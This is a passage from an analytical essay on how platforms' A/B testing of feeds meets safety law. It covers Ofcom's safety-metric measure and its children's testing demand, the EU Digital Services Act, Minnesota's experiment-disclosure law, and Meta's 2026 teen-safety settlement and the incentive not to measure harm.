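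The case for reviewers who are independent of the product team is also weaker than it may seem. Krieger's argument about incentives is a strong reason to let them stop a harmful product, because a team that needs a launch shouldn't be the only judge of its risks. But Eat Your Veggies shows that independent reviewers can have other interests, such as avoiding political criticism, and can use their power against safety changes. Before giving reviewers a veto, a company should ask what those reviewers stand to lose if a harmful product launches or a safety change is blocked.

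Written reasons for an override and a later check of its results are only recommendations so far. They would let a company learn whose judgement to trust. OpenAI could record each time testers object to a model and later compare those objections with users' complaints. Facebook could have recorded how much Kaplan's team and the integrity team each expected a proposal to reduce engagement, then checked both forecasts. Bagchi and colleagues recommend that platforms consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms. Disclosure would also let outsiders study the effects of an override.

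A company could learn even more by keeping a small control group during a temporary override. Facebook had about 195 million daily users in the United States and Canada in late 2020. A control group of 1% would have been about 1.95 million people, roughly three times the number needed to detect a 0.5% change in sessions in the earlier example. Facebook could then have given the employees who wanted to keep the nicer feed an estimate of how keeping it would affect sessions. But the control group would have gone without the protection during a disputed election, so for a measure against violence, the company might reasonably decide that the information wasn't worth the risk.

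## Legal duties that reach into product testing

Companies usually decide which metrics to collect, who may overrule them and whether to publish the results. A law can limit that discretion by requiring a safety metric in a test, a risk assessment before release, or disclosure of results. These duties give the company more information or more to explain, but it still decides whether to launch. A law can also require a feature, such as a time limit, regardless of how it affects sessions. Only this last kind of requirement takes the launch decision away from the company.

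### Ofcom's measure on safety metrics

Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 and writes codes of practice that recommend ways to comply with it. One recommendation, ICU E1, "Collection of safety metrics during on-platform testing of content recommender systems", deals directly with A/B tests. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies it to services that run such tests and have a medium or high risk of at least two specified kinds of illegal harm. The metrics should help a company see whether a change to its feed is likely to show people more illegal content.

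Ofcom first proposed the measure in a consultation draft, which defined on-platform testing as comparing versions of a recommender system live on groups of users. The definition includes A/B tests and multi-armed bandits, which move users towards the "best" version while the test is still running. If "best" means most watched, a bandit can expose more people to a harmful version before anyone checks the safety metric. It also leaves fewer users on the old version for comparison. A test with a 90/10 split needs about 2.8 times as many users in total as one with equal groups to reach the same precision.

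Ofcom submitted the code to the government in December 2024 and issued it on 24 February 2025. The UK government says the code came into force that March. The consolidated draft of June 2026, which includes amendments that were not yet in force, keeps the testing measure.

The measure is narrower than its title suggests. The consultation draft excludes search and systems that suggest people or groups to follow, so it would not cover a test of friend suggestions, which might introduce teenagers to blackmailers. The measure also covers only illegal content, so the code would not require a company to collect any safety metric when testing a break reminder or hidden like counts.

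The consultation draft also distinguishes small, incremental design changes from significant ones, which require a new risk assessment before launch. This distinction is sensible, since nobody could write a full risk assessment for each of 10,000 experiments a year. But small changes add up, and a company might not regard any of them as significant.

Whether the measure applies depends partly on how the company rates its own risks, because a service that rates itself low-risk doesn't have to collect the metrics. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that the regulator examined more than a hundred risk assessments and found "unacceptable issues" with many of them. After Ofcom's feedback, many services changed their risk levels, and Snap made significant changes to its ratings in several key areas. However, Ofcom can't check every service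 this closely.

A company that collects the metrics still chooses its own launch rule. The measure sets no non-inferiority margin and doesn't forbid launching a change that makes a safety metric worse. The test may also be too small to detect a rise in a rare harm, so a company could find no significant change and launch a feed that shows people more illegal content.

The code isn't mandatory either. A company that follows its recommended measures counts as complying with the corresponding duties, but one that uses another method must record what it did and how that meets the duty. This gives companies a legal reason to measure harm, because the metrics help protect them.

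The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation thought the code too weak, and complained in *Holes not fixed* that it wouldn't always require the largest and riskiest companies to include product testing results in their risk assessments. This matters most when many tests each suggest a harm but none establishes it. The annual risk assessment is a natural place to combine those results.

Other parts of the code may catch what a test misses. Large services and those with several risks should track unusual increases in particular kinds of illegal content, using complaints, moderation records and police referrals. Instead of deciding whether each post is a crime, they can count posts that break their own rules against the types of material that include illegal content. This monitoring could detect the combined effect of many launches, but it couldn't identify which of them caused it.

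### The demand to end product testing on children

On 12 March 2026 Ofcom wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, demanding effective minimum ages, protection against grooming, safer feeds and "an end to product testing on children". It gave the companies until 30 April to reply (Ofcom, 2026).

Under the demand, companies must assess the risk of significant updates, such as new AI tools, make them safe for children before release, and tell Ofcom when they have done the assessment. This is milder than the demand's first sentence, "Companies must not test new products on children," which reads like a ban. The law already required the risk assessment, but telling Ofcom about it was new and went beyond what the Act requires.

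Ofcom published the responses on 21 May:

| Company | Telling Ofcom about new risk assessments | Main new commitments on children's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Snap | Will do so | No friend suggestions for children by default; age checks for all UK users |
| Meta | Will do so | A setting for teenagers' connection lists on Instagram; AI detection of sexualised chats; stricter content settings on Facebook |
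| Roblox | Will "endeavour" to do so | Parents can switch off direct chat for under-16s |
| YouTube | Will do so | No significant changes |
| TikTok | Will do so "where required" | No significant changes |

Ofcom's account of the replies doesn't mention any company promising to stop A/B tests on children. Ofcom should now hear about significant launches in advance and can ask for the risk assessments behind them. It would probably not hear about a small ranking experiment, which needs no new risk assessment.

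A literal ban on testing products on children would also stop tests of protections such as Snap's new defaults. In the same report where it repeats the demand, Ofcom says that Snap "has already begun testing" these defaults and welcomes Snap's commitment. Ofcom doesn't say how Snap ran the test, but a protection that changes whom children can find on the app has to be tried with children at some point, because adults have different friends and face different risks.

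If a company can't run a randomised test, it can give the protection to every child at once and compare behaviour before and after. Suppose it blocks night-time notifications on 1 September and late-night use falls by 15% within a month. Most children also go back to school that month, so the company can't tell how much of the fall the block caused. A company that wanted to withdraw the protection could then argue that it had never worked.

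A more precise rule would distinguish between tests by the risk they add. It could allow a company to give a random half of teenagers private accounts by default, since the other half would be no worse off than before. It could require a risk assessment, or a trial with adults, before a test that exposes teenagers to a new danger, such as an untested AI companion. Some cases would be harder, such as a safety feature that might push children towards a less protected app, and the regulator would need to see the plan for those.

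A ban would also cover only the users a company knows are children, so a child who registers as an adult would still be included in experiments. Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 had used at least one of the five most popular services, all of which set a minimum age of 13, although some may have used YouTube through a supervised account.

Ofcom went further on feeds than on testing, sending Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding questions about how they keep harmful material from children. Ofcom (2026) also said it was considering new inspection powers, which would let it require an independent expert's report or watch recommendation and moderation systems at work. It planned a further update in July. On 15 June the UK government announced restrictions on under-16s' use of social media, which could remove many children from these tests.

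The early results of the children's duties are discouraging. In a survey in March and April 2025, about seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks. The duties took effect that July, and the figure was about the same, 73%, in November and December. This comparison has no control group and covers only the first few months after the duties began, so exposure might have risen without them. Still, it suggests that the duties hadn't yet produced a large improvement that children noticed.

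### Risk assessment and researcher access in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess "systemic risks", including risks to children, public health and elections. They must do this every year and before they deploy a feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks. These steps may include testing and adapting a recommender system.

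The TikTok Lite case shows how a duty to assess risks before launch can stop a feature that is good for engagement. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings within weeks because it suspected that TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw them from the EU legally binding. A test of the programme would very likely have shown more time spent, since people were rewarded for watching. But the law stopped the programme only after it had launched, and the programme was a new feature that regulators could easily notice.

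The DSA has the same weakness as the British rules for ordinary ranking changes, because most of the thousands of changes a platform tests each year would not have a critical impact on their own. Article 34 also doesn't specify whether giving a feature to 1% of users in an experiment counts as deploying it. If the experiment doesn't count, a company can expose hundreds of thousands of people to the feature before it has to assess the risk.

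The DSA's data-access rules cover A/B tests. Under Article 40, regulators can require a large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Vetted researchers can ask for internal data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025 and list A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request.

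This access could fill the largest gap in the evidence from Facebook, the lack of a full list of its tests. A researcher could ask a platform for every test in a year that measured exposure to violent posts, including tests of changes that never launched. That would avoid the selection problem of leaked documents. But researchers must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. It can do the same if it doesn't have the data, as when it never measured the harm in question.

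### Disclosure laws in US states

Minnesota went further than the EU by requiring social media platforms to publish descriptions of the product experiments they run on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions and results. The state passed the law in 2024, and it took effect in July 2025.

Keeping each test below 1,000 users to avoid the law would make most tests useless. With about 500 users per group and the figures for sessions used earlier, a test could reliably detect only changes of about 18% or more, while companies make launch decisions based on changes of less than 1%. The threshold therefore covers nearly every test that could inform a launch. The largest platforms would produce a very large number of reports, and readers might struggle to find the few that concern safety.

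Courts have been sceptical of related laws. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act would have required companies to write a report on how each new product or feature might harm children before they offered it. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking that requirement, holding that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about the harm their services might do and act as censors for the state. The following month the same court ruled against parts of another Californian law, which required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

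Minnesota's law raises the same constitutional question, but courts could answer it differently. "Sessions fell by 0.3%" is a fact about an experiment, and American courts give states more room to require factual statements about a product than opinions on a controversial subject. But reports that are more useful for safety also contain more judgement. A company that reports how a feature affected exposure to hateful posts, for example, has to say which posts were hateful. British and EU regulators can ask for that judgement because the First Amendment doesn't apply to them.

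### The 2026 verdicts and Meta's settlement

American states have had more success by suing over the products themselves. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In the same week a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had harmed her. The verdicts required payment for past decisions but didn't specify what either company had to launch.

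In August 2026, eight days into the trial of the states' case in Oakland, Meta agreed to a settlement while denying the allegations. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay them between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. These payments run over ten years. A separate agreement with Texas, worth more than $1 billion, could bring the total to roughly $18 billion.

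The required features include several that Meta had once tested, weakened or made optional. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., which also needs a parent to lift it
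- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year
- no display of the number of likes or reactions
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Lost revenue counted against hiding like counts in 2020, but under the judgment it no longer matters for teenagers. Meta's staff also don't have to defend the fall in sessions that a two-hour limit will cause. Managers had feared such a fall from a default break reminder. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the judgment took effect the day after the court entered it, and that Meta has six months to make the product changes.

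The limit will mostly affect heavy users. Ofcom's figures for Snapchat, which isn't part of the settlement, illustrate how heavy use can be. The top quarter of users aged 8 to 14 averaged 4 hours 20 minutes a day. Holding a teenager with that habit to two hours would cut their use by 54%, but the limit wouldn't affect one who spends 40 minutes a day.

If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar terms, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. These conditions address a weakness of rules for a single company, which is that teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Similarly, people whose browser extension hid toxic posts spent more time on sites where it hid nothing. The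 judge doubted that the extra payments would ever come due, because the other companies weren't parties to the case. The lawyers replied that states were suing those companies too, or considering laws with similar requirements, the Daily Journal reports.

An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of state attorneys general must both approve, monitors compliance with the settlement. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement* says the auditor can see raw data, internal documents and systems, speak to staff and take concerns directly to the states. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

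The only numerical performance target in the attorney general's summary requires Meta to respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. This is a process metric, and it allows the other 10% of reports to wait longer. If those are the most complicated cases, they may include some of the most serious. The summary includes no target for harm itself, such as the number of teenagers who receive sexual messages from adults, no rules for A/B tests, and no end date for the required features.

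That leaves Meta room to reduce the features' effect while still offering them. It could test several versions of the screen that asks a parent to lift the two-hour limit and launch the one that most parents accept. If the share of parents who lift the limit rose from 20% to 40%, a quarter of the teenagers it had protected would lose it, and Meta would still offer every required feature. Nobody has reported that Meta plans such a test, but the judge worried about ways round the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents are unable or unwilling to supervise them. An auditor with access to raw data could track the share of teenagers who still have the limit and ask to see any experiment that reduced that share.

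A fixed list of features can also be wrong. A one-hour limit might do much more good than a two-hour one, or the night block might matter and the daily limit might not. The settlement will produce useful evidence only if someone compares teenagers with and without each feature, which a phased start would allow. If Meta gave a random half of teenagers the night block a month before the rest, it could measure the block's effect on sleep and late-night use and still give it to every teenager within the six months.

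### The incentive not to measure

Much of the evidence in these lawsuits came from Meta's own research. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports testimony that Meta's internal studies showed more harm than the company admitted in public. A company's lawyers could conclude that running the studies was a mistake, since the plaintiffs could not have quoted the result on how hiding like counts affected teenagers if Instagram had never measured it.

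A simple model shows when this reasoning would win. Let *B* be what the company gains from knowing about a harm, *p* the chance that a study finds harm and becomes public, and *L* the cost to the company if that happens. A company that considers only its own interests runs the study if:

*B* > *pL*

Suppose the knowledge is worth $2 million, the chance is 10% and the cost is $100 million. Then *pL* is $10 million, so the company doesn't run the study. A law that requires it to publish whatever it finds might raise *p* to 30%, which makes *pL* $30 million and the study even less attractive. If the law also imposes an expected penalty for failing to measure, the company runs the study once that penalty exceeds $28 million. Requiring disclosure alone can therefore reduce measurement, but adding a duty to measure can prevent this.

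The model leaves out a benefit of measuring. A company that finds a harm early can fix it and avoid some of the lawsuits it would have caused. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest for a company that doesn't expect to act on what it finds. Ignorance is also a weaker defence than it seems, because victims, former employees and outside researchers can show harm without the company's data, and a jury may see the failure to look for harm as negligence in itself.

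The evidence that disclosure makes companies measure less is indirect. Managers at Instagram declined to test a default break reminder partly because it would be hard to withdraw afterwards. This shows that staff can avoid a test because of what might follow, but these managers were worried about usage and appearances, and no disclosure law was involved. Companies also can't easily stop experimenting, because they need the same tests to improve the product. They would more likely keep the engagement metrics and drop the ones that measure harm. A rule that only requires companies to publish results would then make public many tests that didn't measure safety.

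For product testing, Ofcom's approach is better designed than a pure disclosure law because it tells companies to collect safety metrics if they already test their feeds, and treats them as compliant if they follow its measures. A regulator could go further by naming a few harms that every large test must measure and the smallest increase in each that the test must be able to detect. Companies could then no longer avoid a bad result on those harms by leaving out the metric or running a test too small to detect the increase.

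A company risks less by reporting test results to a regulator in confidence than by publishing them, so confidential reports may be franker. But the public then can't check what the regulator does with them. Snap and Meta answered Ofcom's demands in confidential letters, and only TikTok published a version of its reply, as a blog post. Ofcom called this a missed opportunity. One compromise would be to give regulators and vetted researchers the full results quickly and publish totals later, such as how many tested changes worsened a safety metric and how many of those the company launched anyway.
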